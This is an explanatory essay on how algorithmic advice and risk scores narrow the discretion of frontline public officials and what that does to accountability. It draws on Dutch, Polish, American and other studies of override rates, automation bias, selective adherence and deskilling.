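# How algorithmic advice narrows the choices of public officials, and what this does to accountability

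## What a decision space is and why accountability depends on it

Public bodies decide millions of individual cases a year, such as whether a family gets a housing allowance or whether a visa applicant has to come in for an interview. Most of this work falls to frontline officials such as caseworkers, police officers and visa officers, whom academics call "street-level bureaucrats". Many agencies now give these officials decision support, which is software that scores, sorts, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. Agencies usually introduce these tools as advice. The official may depart from the output (an override), and the official's name stays on the decision. Who can answer for a wrong decision depends partly on whether the official still had a real choice.

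Researchers who study decentralised health services use the term "decision space" for the choice that a central authority leaves to people lower down. *Opening decision spaces* (2024), a case study of public health management in South Africa, adds that officials can stretch this space informally by bending rules that nobody enforces. *Implementation research protocol on the national community health policy in Guinea* (2023) separates the choice that officials have on paper from the power they wield in practice. The same distinction applies to a single caseworker deciding a claim. The lawful layer of her decision space contains the options that law and policy permit, and her discretion is her freedom to choose among them. The practical layer contains the options she can carry out with the software, time and supervisor she has. Once a machine recommends an answer, it also makes sense to separate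 a considered layer, which contains the options she thinks of and weighs before she decides.

Suppose a housing benefit claim arrives five weeks late, and the regulations let the caseworker refuse it, pay from the day the form came in, or backdate the payment if the claimant had a good reason for the delay. If the legislature abolishes backdating, the lawful layer shrinks, though the backdating button may stay on her screen for months and she may still wonder why the form was late. If instead a software update removes the button, or a manager adds a forty-minute form to it without lowering the daily target, the regulations still allow backdating and she still thinks of it, but in practice she can't do it. A third kind of change leaves the law and the button in place but adds a line at the top of the screen reading "late claim, refuse". After a few hundred such claims, she may stop asking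 about reasons, and backdating may no longer occur to her even though she could still do it. Anyone can find the first change in the statute book and the second in the software's change log, but the change in what she considers leaves no trace.

### Why frontline officials have so much choice

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), the standard account of frontline discretion, argues that the decisions of teachers, police officers and welfare workers, along with the routines they invent to cope with too many cases, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature can set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but what a citizen gets still depends on the official who handles the case.

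Lipsky thought that more detailed rules often increase officials' discretion. Welfare regulations in most American departments were encyclopedic and changed constantly, so staff could only enforce them selectively, and they used discretion in choosing which rules to invoke. He gave three reasons why discretion persists at the front line. First, many situations are too complicated to handle with a fixed procedure. Second, society wants some compassion as well as impartiality, and compassion requires someone to look at the particular case. Third, discretion supports officials' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that officials hold the key to their well-being, which helps to make the welfare state legitimate.

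Officials also defend their freedom to choose, which in practice is sometimes wider than the law allows. Lipsky gives the example of doctors in US Veterans Administration hospitals, who for a long time were not allowed to treat outpatients. The exception was people awaiting admission, who might need a blood test before surgery, but remarkably few people on that list ever entered hospital. When the agency finally allowed outpatient care, one hospital's new programme took in 148 patients in five months, while its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one people moved directly from the old list to the new programme. Lipsky inferred that the doctors had been treating outpatients all along by listing them as awaiting admission.

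### Where discretion goes when software arrives

Lipsky did not believe that society was ready to hand decisions about people to machines and programmed formats. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes large Dutch agencies, some of which had already handed over most of these decisions. Its main case is student grants. Officials once handled these grants, knew many of the applicants, and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were getting on.

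The grants department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print the officer's decision. To automate one step, the department had to standardise the step before it. Printed decisions required a template, and a template required categories. Once officers assessed applications by category, they knew exactly which facts they needed, so the department could collect those facts with a standard form. By the early 1980s, officers could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. They still formally assessed each application, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". The law still gave officers more discretion than this until 1986, when a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in such detail that little legal discretion remained. After that, form processors replaced the allocating officers, and a person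 considered the merits of an application only if the student lodged an objection.

Bovens and Zouridis call the intermediate stage a screen-level bureaucracy and its successor, in which nobody handles individual cases, a system-level bureaucracy. Their central claim is that discretion moves to the people who design the system. Designers decide what a vague statutory term means in code and which databases to link, and these choices affect every applicant at once. The designers of the student-finance system, for instance, built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that the administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under if-then rules, which later writers sometimes forget, and left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

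Eighteen years later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extended the argument in *Automated Discretion*. They found that software developers had gained freedom and that data analysts had joined them. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building had no formal authority to decide anything, but in effect steered much of the software development. The paper also describes how software shapes the work left to people. In 2014 the computer settled 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications and some 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Fraud-risk rules picked out the remaining returns for a tax official. This triage, the sorting of cases before an official examines them, narrows what she can do without changing any single decision she makes, because she never sees the cases that the software has already dealt with. Formal authority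 stayed the same, since a minister or senior manager still had to approve each new application or link between databases.

Other researchers doubt that so much discretion is lost at the front line. Zouridis and colleagues themselves report a study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that operational staff in such agencies still interpreted and chose, but out of their managers' sight. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue more generally that AI redistributes discretion among levels of an organisation rather than simply restricting it. In the Spanish region of Valencia, a system alerts civil servants to possible irregularities in public procurement, and they use the alerts as starting points and may disregard them. Danish job-placement caseworkers discuss borderline risk scores with each other before acting on them.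 Goldsmith and Yang chose these cases as illustrations, so they show that frontline judgement can survive, but not how often it does. The Valencian civil servants also found the system's logic hard to follow and were unsure who was responsible, and the Danish caseworkers said that the scores drew attention towards easier clients.

Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 empirical studies in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (2026), which gives a rough idea of how often algorithmic tools narrow officials' discretion. They classify the overall effect as curtailment in social welfare (13 studies) and employment services (four). They find that tools partly supported officials' judgement in permits and similar administration (two) and in the courts (one), and that officials' judgement continued much as before in policing (one). The findings outside welfare and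 employment rest on only four studies, so the contrast between sectors is suggestive at best.

The two camps hold similar views, since a transfer of discretion to designers is also a redistribution. They disagree about how much discretion the official keeps. Where the rest goes matters a good deal for accountability, because a court or an ombudsman will usually begin with the person or office named on the decision.

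### What an official needs in order to answer for a decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and defend what it did. The forum may then ask questions and reach a verdict, which can have consequences for the actor. This definition is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything good in government, and one can check whether a case meets it. Each part of the definition assumes something about the official, as the late housing claim shows.

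The official first informs the forum of what she did and on what basis. This requires a record and some conduct to report; if she only clicked through a recommendation, she has little to report. She must then justify the decision. To justify a refusal, she has to explain why she did not backdate the payment, and she can't do that honestly if she never considered backdating. The considered layer matters most at this stage. When the forum asks questions, she has to understand the tool's output well enough to answer them. An appeal body can't learn from "The system marked it as refuse" whether the claimant was in hospital when the form was due.

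Judgement depends on the practical layer. A forum that condemns her for refusing assumes that she could have done something else, and if the backdating field had been removed from the software, it is condemning the wrong person. Bovens counts informal consequences such as public embarrassment along with fines and disciplinary measures, and holds that the possibility of a sanction is enough. He adds that, in fairness, a forum that singles out an individual should go by that person's actual contribution and disregard formal position. This applies well to decision support, where an official can formally be the decision-maker but contribute only a keystroke, as the Dutch grants officer of the early 1980s did.

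If the frontline official can't answer for a decision, someone else has to, and it may be hard to identify who. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, in which so many people shape a public decision that outsiders can't tell who did what. Decision support adds developers, analysts and often a supplier to those people. One way round the problem is to hold the organisation to account as a single body, which is roughly what happened when the Dutch court rejected the travel-expenses rule. Nobody had to establish which clerk had processed the student's form. So accountability is still possible when the decision space at the front line is narrow, but it can't come from the frontline official. An agency that keeps naming her as the decision-maker directs the forum to someone who can explain little. Publishing the code would give a forum material to work with, but on Bovens's definition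 accountability also requires the forum itself and someone obliged to answer to it.

Accountability also works in advance. Bovens notes that officials anticipate a forum's criticism and adjust what they do. This depends on felt accountability, which is an official's expectation of having to answer for a decision. Software may weaken that expectation. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, studied the Swedish town of Trelleborg, where software alone makes about a third of decisions on social assistance. Caseworkers keep final responsibility, but they believed the system had relieved them of some of it. The study is mostly favourable to the reform. But its evidence on this point is thin. The researchers conducted eleven interviews with local politicians, managers and caseworkers, spoke to no applicants, and did not examine whether the decisions were fair.

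### When narrowing is justified and when it is erosion

There is a strong case for taking choices away from officials. Under the old Dutch grants scheme, officials gave girls less money than boys because they reasoned that a girl could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis remark that an expert system would not take the car into account. Lipsky, who is often read as a defender of frontline discretion, also criticised its failures bluntly, writing that overloaded officials at their worst give in to favouritism and stereotyping. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule that took the choice of housing project away from staff in order to integrate the projects racially, and Lipsky cites it to show how officials use existing provisions to get around such reforms.

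Narrowing can also reduce error. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when an expert system fully supported them. Most of the mistakes occurred where the system covered only part of the problem and civil servants relied on it anyway. Because of this finding, Bovens and Zouridis suggest in a footnote that the half-automated office, with an official at a screen, may be only the third-best arrangement. Narrowing sometimes helps accountability too, because, as Goldsmith and Yang point out, auditors find it hard to apply one standard to decisions that officials have tailored to each case.

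A public body may therefore narrow an official's decision space for good reasons. A reasonable way to tell this from erosion is to check for four warning signs, any of which is grounds for suspicion: nobody decided on the narrowing, nothing records it, it is hard to undo, or nobody can explain the result. Being hard to undo is probably the weakest sign on its own, since legislatures make some rules hard to change on purpose.

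All four appear in the Dutch research. Bovens and Zouridis call the transformation of the agencies they studied "insidious" because politicians approved amendments and computer budgets, but there was never an open debate on whether the change was desirable. Goldsmith and Yang describe Jorna and Wagenaar's study of Dutch subsidies, in which a monitoring system recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they had used. Gualdi and Cordella, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2021), argue from theory that rules become very difficult to change once an agency has rewritten them as code. Zouridis and colleagues give an example from the child-benefit and tax systems, where staff who withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete the code that stood for it and could only attach a note that it was inaccurate, while other agencies used the same data. After years of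 additions to old software, the rules in both systems were "virtually untraceable", even for the agencies' own IT experts.

The amount of choice an official loses does not determine whether the loss counts as erosion. Until 1990 a Dutch prosecutor could lower a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. A new law introduced fixed administrative fines and removed that option. The cut was severe and perhaps unjust, but the legislature enacted it, the statute records it, a later statute could reverse it, and any driver can understand a fixed fine. The grants officers of the early 1980s had formally lost nothing, yet their case looks much more like erosion.

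### What an override rate can and cannot prove

An agency may want to show that its officials still judge for themselves, perhaps because a law requires human oversight (a person able to understand, check and change what a system produces). It will probably cite the override rate, which is the share of cases in which officials depart from the system's output. This rate is simple to collect but easy to misread, as a calculation with invented figures shows.

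Suppose an official decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Working alone, she would disagree with the tool in 200 of them. Since there are only two possible answers, one side must be right each time. The tool is right in 120 of these cases and the official in 80. When she sees the tool's answer before deciding, she overrides it 30 times, and every override is correct.

Her override rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. Among the 200 disputed cases, she would have made 120 errors alone, and the tool alone would have made 80. Together they make 50, the tool's 80 minus the 30 she caught, which a manager could fairly call a success. But she would have decided all 50 of those cases correctly had she not deferred to the tool. In each file, the decision matches the recommendation and no objection is recorded. If one of the 50 people appeals, the forum will find an official who apparently agreed with the tool.

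She was not obviously wrong to give way. If she can't tell in which disputes she is right, it is sensible to follow a tool that is right in 60% of them. Less flattering explanations include automation bias (following the output when one's own information gives good reason not to) and selective adherence (following it mainly when it agrees with what one already believed), but the 3% figure is not evidence for either. Very different offices could report the same figure. The table compares this example with two others, also invented.

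| Invented office | Disputed cases, and how many the official alone gets right | Overrides, and how many are correct | Errors left in the disputed cases | Errors the official alone would have avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | 200, of which 80 | 30, of which 30 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 200, of which 80 | 30, of which 12 | 86 | 68 |
| C | 30, of which 30 | 30, of which 30 | 0 | 0 |

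In office B the official overrides the tool but is no good at picking which cases to override, so the office makes slightly more errors than the tool's 80. In office C she never defers to the tool. All three offices report an override rate of 3%. We therefore cannot tell from the rate alone whether an official is deferring to the tool or using it well. A higher rate would be just as ambiguous, since it might reflect an alert official, a bad tool or stubbornness.

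The offices differ in how the official would have decided on her own, and no one can recover that from the files afterwards, so she has to record it first. In a blind decision, she commits to an answer before seeing the tool's output, on every case or on a random sample, and makes the final decision after seeing it. The agency can then count how often she changed her mind. To learn whether she was right to change it, the agency also needs an independent check on the correct answer, for example from a second reviewer who has seen neither her answer nor the tool's. The method takes time, and an official who knows that the tool's answer is coming may take less care over her own.

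Putri and Syahrina report a study by Kolkman and colleagues of paralegals who prepared cases for judges. The paralegals correctly identified the judge's decision 67% of the time without a system's suggestions and only 48% of the time with them. Putri and Syahrina offer this as a sign that the staff did not surrender to the system's suggestions. The figures don't show that, because accuracy would also fall if the paralegals had followed poor suggestions. Distinguishing the two explanations would require each paralegal's answer to the same case before and after the suggestion appeared.

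## Experiments on how officials respond to algorithmic advice

Experiments can show what an official would have decided without the tool, which an agency's files can't. Researchers give the same cases to two similar groups, show the tool's advice to only one of them, and compare the decisions. Alternatively, they ask each participant for a decision before showing the advice. These experiments are less realistic than actual casework because the cases are usually invented, nobody goes to jail or loses a benefit as a result, and many participants have never worked for a public body.

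### Following advice against the evidence

Much of this research began with a worry about automation bias, which researchers had found in highly automated work such as aviation and health care. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she overlooks obvious hardship because the screen shows no flag. She makes an error of commission if she refuses a late claim because the screen reads "refuse", even though the file contains a hospital letter. An auditor will find the omission harder to spot, since the file contains no bad recommendation to question.

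Two linked Dutch experiments tested for automation bias in a public-sector task, the assessment of teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the researchers concluded that they had found no automation bias.

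Comparing algorithmic advice with advice from human experts shows only whether people defer more to machines, not whether they defer too much to both. Caseworkers who get a new tool usually had no adviser before, so a comparison between advice and no advice is more useful to an agency.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to that comparison. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target to identify. Each cadet answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Recording the first answer let the researchers distinguish between giving up a right answer for wrong advice and rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm more closely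 matched what its advice deserved than the public's did.

Kahn and colleagues think that military training, including West Point's teaching on AI, probably helped, but they accept that they can't prove it. The two groups differed in other ways. West Point selects its cadets, and the 236 who took part, of 529 invited, earned a small amount of course credit. The public had also answered in an earlier survey, when fewer people had much experience with AI. The result still gives some reason to doubt that everyone who sees a recommendation will follow it.

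Officials may need more training as tools improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This makes sense, because someone who has checked two hundred recommendations and found them all correct comes to see checking as a waste of time. A pilot can therefore mislead an agency, because officials who catch a less accurate tool's errors in the first month may miss the rarer errors of its successor.

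### Following advice that fits

The second teacher experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern known as selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The pattern did not appear when the researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants. They ran that version soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, and they suspected that the scandal had made officials more cautious.

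In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) also tested serving officials, in this case 124 Dutch street-level police officers. Each officer read up to three short scenarios in which a mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, gave advice on fencing off the area around a crime. The advice either matched or contradicted the officer's intuitive professional judgement, and it came with or without an explanation. Across 294 observations, officers trusted and followed the advice more when it matched their judgement. Explanations had no detectable effect on their trust.

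Selten and colleagues read this as evidence of confirmation bias rather than automation bias. The finding on trust supports them, but the finding on behaviour is harder to interpret, because an officer who ignored the system completely would also "follow" it whenever it happened to agree with her. The experiment does show that these officers did not give way easily when the system disagreed. Whether that is good depends on who was right. Selten and colleagues point out that officers can correct a faulty system but are unlikely to let a fair one correct their own biases. The experiment found no effect of explanations, though a sample of 124 could miss a modest one. The result should still worry any agency that expects an explanation on the screen to change minds.

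Selective adherence may be the more awkward of the two problems for accountability. Suppose a caseworker distrusts a certain group of claimants. She accepts the tool's "refuse" recommendation for them but overrides it for people she finds more credible. An appeal body reviewing one of these refusals sees an official and a tool that apparently reached the same conclusion separately, so the tool's output seems to support a decision shaped by her prejudice. Because the problem isn't visible in any single file, an auditor would have to compare how often she overrides similar recommendations for different groups, and very few claimants are in a position to ask for that.

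### How a risk score changes the weighing

In the experiments above, the system offered an answer that people could accept or reject. Many public-sector tools give only a number, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, and leave the official to decide what to do about it. Supporters assume that a more accurate number will improve decisions as long as the official remains free to decide. Green and Chen (2021) tested that assumption in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

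They start from the fact that officials must weigh risk against other considerations. A judge deciding on bail must weigh the risk that a defendant will abscond or reoffend against the defendant's liberty. A government lender must weigh the risk of default against the programme's purpose of helping people whom banks turn away. A score might change the official's estimate of the risk, but it might also change how much weight the official gives to risk relative to other considerations. Policy would then shift without anyone having decided to change it.

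Green and Chen designed an experiment to separate these two effects. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 1,040 of them to bail cases and 1,100 to home-improvement loans. Some participants saw only a short profile of each person. Others also saw a risk score from 0% to 100%, with no recommendation. A quarter of the participants only estimated risk and the rest only made decisions, because asking people to estimate risk before deciding would have drawn their attention to it even if they saw no score. For each case, the researchers used the average estimate from the first group as a measure of the risk that the second group perceived.

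Green and Chen then fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a decision (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) to the perceived risk. If r is the perceived risk in steps of ten percentage points, the results for detention before trial were:

- without the score: log odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r
- with the score: log odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87r

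The number in front of r measures how strongly risk affects the decision. Every extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Participants who saw the score detained fewer people when perceived risk was below about 42%, where the two lines cross, and more when it was above. In the loan cases, the number in front of r hardly changed, but the score roughly doubled the odds of refusal at every level of risk. The percentages in the table are rounded and calculated from the published coefficients.

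| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% | 37% | 62% |

The score should have helped loan applicants, because it lowered participants' average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. Yet participants refused 23.1% of applications with the score and 22.1% without it, which is not a significant difference. Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only the estimates and not how participants weighed the risk. Refusals fell to 14.9% in that simulation, compared with 23.2% when it included the change in weighing. Green and Chen use this difference of 8.3 percentage points to measure the applicants' loss.

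The same kind of simulation gave more mixed results for the bail cases. The change in weighing cut the detention rate by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between the two rates widened from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, although risk weighed more heavily in their own decisions. An official in the same position could sincerely give a court a wrong account of her reasons. Her override rate would not show the score's influence either, because a score without a recommendation gives her nothing to override. The score would have changed only the considered layer of her decision space.

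The loan result is open to doubt because participants were paid differently. Those who estimated risk could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy, while those who made decisions received a flat fee and may have given the score less attention. If so, they would have continued to think applicants were risky, and refusals would have stayed high without any change in how they weighed risk. They did not ignore the score entirely, since refusals tended to fall more for applicants whose estimated risk had fallen more, but this relationship was weak. The doubt applies less to the bail result, because the average risk estimate there fell only from 40.6% to 38.9%.

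A bigger uncertainty is whether officials would behave like these participants, who were members of the public. Green and Chen acknowledge that professional knowledge and identity shape how people respond to a score, but they also mention an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. A risk score made those judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment recorded only their decisions, so it can't show whether the judges changed their estimate of the risk or gave risk more weight.

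### Whether officials still expect to answer

An official who has less influence over a decision may also feel less responsible for it. Researchers tested this in a survey experiment with 190 traffic police officers in the Chinese province of Henan. Using AI made the officers feel less accountable because they felt they had less discretion. The Trelleborg caseworkers described much the same thing, though only in interviews. Neither study shows that officials who feel less accountable also check their files less carefully.

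The police officers may well have been right to feel less responsible. If software largely determines an outcome, an official who feels less responsible for it is judging her own contribution as Bovens thinks a forum should. But if her name is still on the decision, a court or ombudsman will question someone who did not expect to be questioned and had little reason to take notes.

Officials may also defer to an algorithm because they expect to answer for their decisions. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University London, describes this pressure on experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a set of reactions to a study of doctors. An expert who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend having overruled it, so she may find it less risky to agree. An official could then feel much less accountable when she accepts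 the output than when she departs from it. Telling such an official that she is personally responsible would only make her more cautious about overriding it.

An agency gives officials more reason to accept a tool's recommendations if it requires a written reason for each override but none for an acceptance. It could reduce this imbalance by also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances. This would take time, but it would give anyone who later reviews the decisions a record of the official's reasons in some cases where the official and the tool agreed.

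### What months of routine use may do

These experiments were short. Green and Chen's participants took 19 minutes on average, and the typical West Point cadet took 12. Experiments of this length can't show how using a tool every day for months affects people, or whether they can still do the job without it.

Medicine offers some evidence. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Because of a trial under way there, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.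 A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In unaided examinations, this share fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to prompts become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without them, but they also list many reasons for caution. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors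 with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers did not have data on how long each doctor inspected the bowel, which would have helped to separate haste from lost ability.

Two other figures in the study make the drop harder to interpret. The number of advanced adenomas found per unaided examination did not change (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the drop seems to be in less serious growths. In the later period, doctors working with the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found on their own in the earlier period, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, but it seems at least as likely that something else, such as the workload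 or the mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without the AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

A Japanese study found no such decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), Okumura's team followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. The study was not randomised and covered only one hospital, so it does not overturn the Polish result. But it ran much longer than the Polish study's six months, and its findings make it hard to claim that AI erodes skill in general.

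*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about Okumura's Japanese study, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI. The detection rate for invasive cancer was more than double the rate with AI. The letter suggests that the system may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If that is right, a tool can raise the number that managers watch while making the work worse. The Danish caseworkers who said that scores drew attention towards easier clients described a similar problem, and both problems can occur without anyone losing a skill.

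It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a benefits office. A doctor scans a moving image for something that is either there or not, and a laboratory can confirm what she finds. A caseworker interprets rules and questions people, and often never learns whether she decided correctly. Her skill might last longer because it depends less on quick perception, but it might also fade unnoticed because nobody corrects her. The Polish doctors also had decades of unaided practice to fall back on. A recruit who has never decided a claim without a recommendation has no unaided skill to lose, so a before-and-after comparison would not show what she had failed to learn.

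The Polish on-off schedule would transfer to public agencies more easily than the result. An agency could switch its tool off on random days and have independent reviewers assess decisions made with and without it. To detect a decline, it would also need to collect a few months of decisions before the launch. If the problem were habit, regular days without the tool might fix it, but lost skill would require retraining.

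### How citizens see control

An agency whose staff can no longer decide without a tool will struggle to give it up. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) call this dependency in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They start from principal-agent theory, which political scientists use to study what happens when someone (the principal) delegates work to a person or body (the agent) that they can't fully supervise. A capable agent is useful, but the more its competence exceeds the principal's, the harder it is to monitor or overrule. Wuttke and colleagues use this theory to derive three tests for AI in government: whether people can assess its decisions, whether the government can reverse the delegation, and whether people can contest the outcome. For the late housing claim, this means checking whether anyone can find out why the screen showed "refuse", whether the office could go back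 to deciding such claims itself, and whether the claimant could get the refusal changed.

Wuttke and colleagues fear what they call "failure by success". Early savings in time and money encourage a government to use AI more widely, so officials do less of the work themselves and lose expertise. When people begin to object, the government may no longer have the staff to take the work back.

A survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom tested how citizens react to AI in government. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, one each on tax, welfare and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, and others had AI doing it with clear benefits. A third set added a paragraph on one of three problems with AI: dependency, decisions that people could not contest, or decisions that they could not assess. When the descriptions mentioned only the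 benefits of AI, average trust in government was 3.71 on the researchers' scale, compared with 3.21 for human officials. Even so, participants' sense of losing control was 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale. The added paragraphs had a much larger effect. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 for human officials to 5.36 with the paragraph on contesting decisions and 5.43 with either of the others. Trust fell below its level for human officials, and about two-thirds of participants or more wanted the state to use less AI.

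The effects are large, but the comparison favours human officials. The AI descriptions included a paragraph of negative information and the human description did not, although human offices can also be opaque and hard to challenge. Reminding participants of this might have increased their sense of lost control under human officials too. The experiment also varied what people knew at one moment and did not follow them over time, so it did not test the decline that "failure by success" predicts.

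A citizen's feeling of control is also not a measure of how much choice an official has. People may feel comfortable with an office whose staff approve every recommendation unread, because a human name appears on the letter. The three problems lowered perceived control by nearly the same amount, so a government can learn little from Wuttke and colleagues' results about whether to spend first on explanations, staff who can work without the tool, or a better appeals process.

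## Job centres in Poland and police in Spain: advice that officials could change but rarely did

Outside experiments, most evidence about deference comes from override rates, interviews and court cases. Two European systems offer some of each. Polish job centres used a questionnaire to determine what help an unemployed person could get, and Spanish police use one to determine how much protection to give a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner. Officials in both countries could change the result, but Polish clerks did so in just under 1% of cases and Spanish officers in about 5%.

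### The Polish questionnaire and its three profiles

Until 2014, Polish law allocated job programmes to broad target groups. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe complaints that this arrangement was opaque and arbitrary, that treatment varied between areas, and that officials favoured clients who would be easy to place. Policy-makers promised that a computer-based classification would be objective, unlike officials' judgements. The old Dutch grants scheme had faced similar criticism.

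Under the new system, a job-centre clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers on a computer. Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher at the London School of Economics, reports that the software used eight items from the person's registration, such as age and length of unemployment, and 15 from the interview. The questions were multiple-choice, so the clerk had to fit each person's circumstances to one of the options. According to GISWatch, a series of country reports on digital rights, each answer was worth 0 to 8 points. The points measured how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to enter or return to it. The software then assigned the person one of three profiles.

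A person's profile determined what help they could legally receive. People in Profile I could get job offers and careers advice, and things like training only in justified cases. Those in Profile II could use most of the job centre's programmes, including training and subsidised work. Profile III was for people furthest from employment, who were excluded from most of these programmes and were mainly offered special schemes that combined job-seeking with social support. Niklas gives the shares as 2% in Profile I, 65% in Profile II and 33% in Profile III.

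The clerk could accept or refuse the computer's result. A government memorandum published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, calls the questionnaire an auxiliary tool and states that the clerk who conducts the interview makes the final decision. But once she had accepted Profile III for someone, she couldn't offer that person an ordinary training course, even if she thought it would help, unless she changed the profile first. So if she accepted a profile without much thought, she also gave up lawful options she might have wanted later.

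### Why Polish clerks rarely refused

The best available figure for Polish overrides comes from *Poland*, a report by the Berlin-based research group AlgorithmWatch. It cites early statistics showing that clerks overrode the tool's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. If every override had moved someone out of Profile III, they would have reached only about 3% of the people in it. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors. The labour ministry had also given them mixed messages. It introduced the tool as advice but wanted job centres to decide in a more standardised way, which frequent overrides would have worked against.

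These explanations have little to do with trust in computers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found from interviews, documents and statistics that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. They trace this to the ambiguous policy, how local managers passed it on, electronic monitoring and working conditions. *How Context Matters*, another paper on the Polish system, adds professionalism and the technology itself. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental shortcuts that lead people to over-rely on machines and neglected their work setting. Most of the experiments described earlier have this limitation, because participants in an online study have no supervisor and no clients waiting to be seen.

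The 2022 study also found that some clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. The questionnaire offers an obvious way to do this, since a clerk who knows which answers lead to Profile III can record a different answer to get the profile she wants. Her file then contains no override, although she has used her own judgement. The override rate therefore understates how much discretion Polish clerks kept, by an unknown amount. Hidden discretion also weakens accountability, because an auditor sees answers that the unemployed person may never have given and a profile that seems to follow from them.

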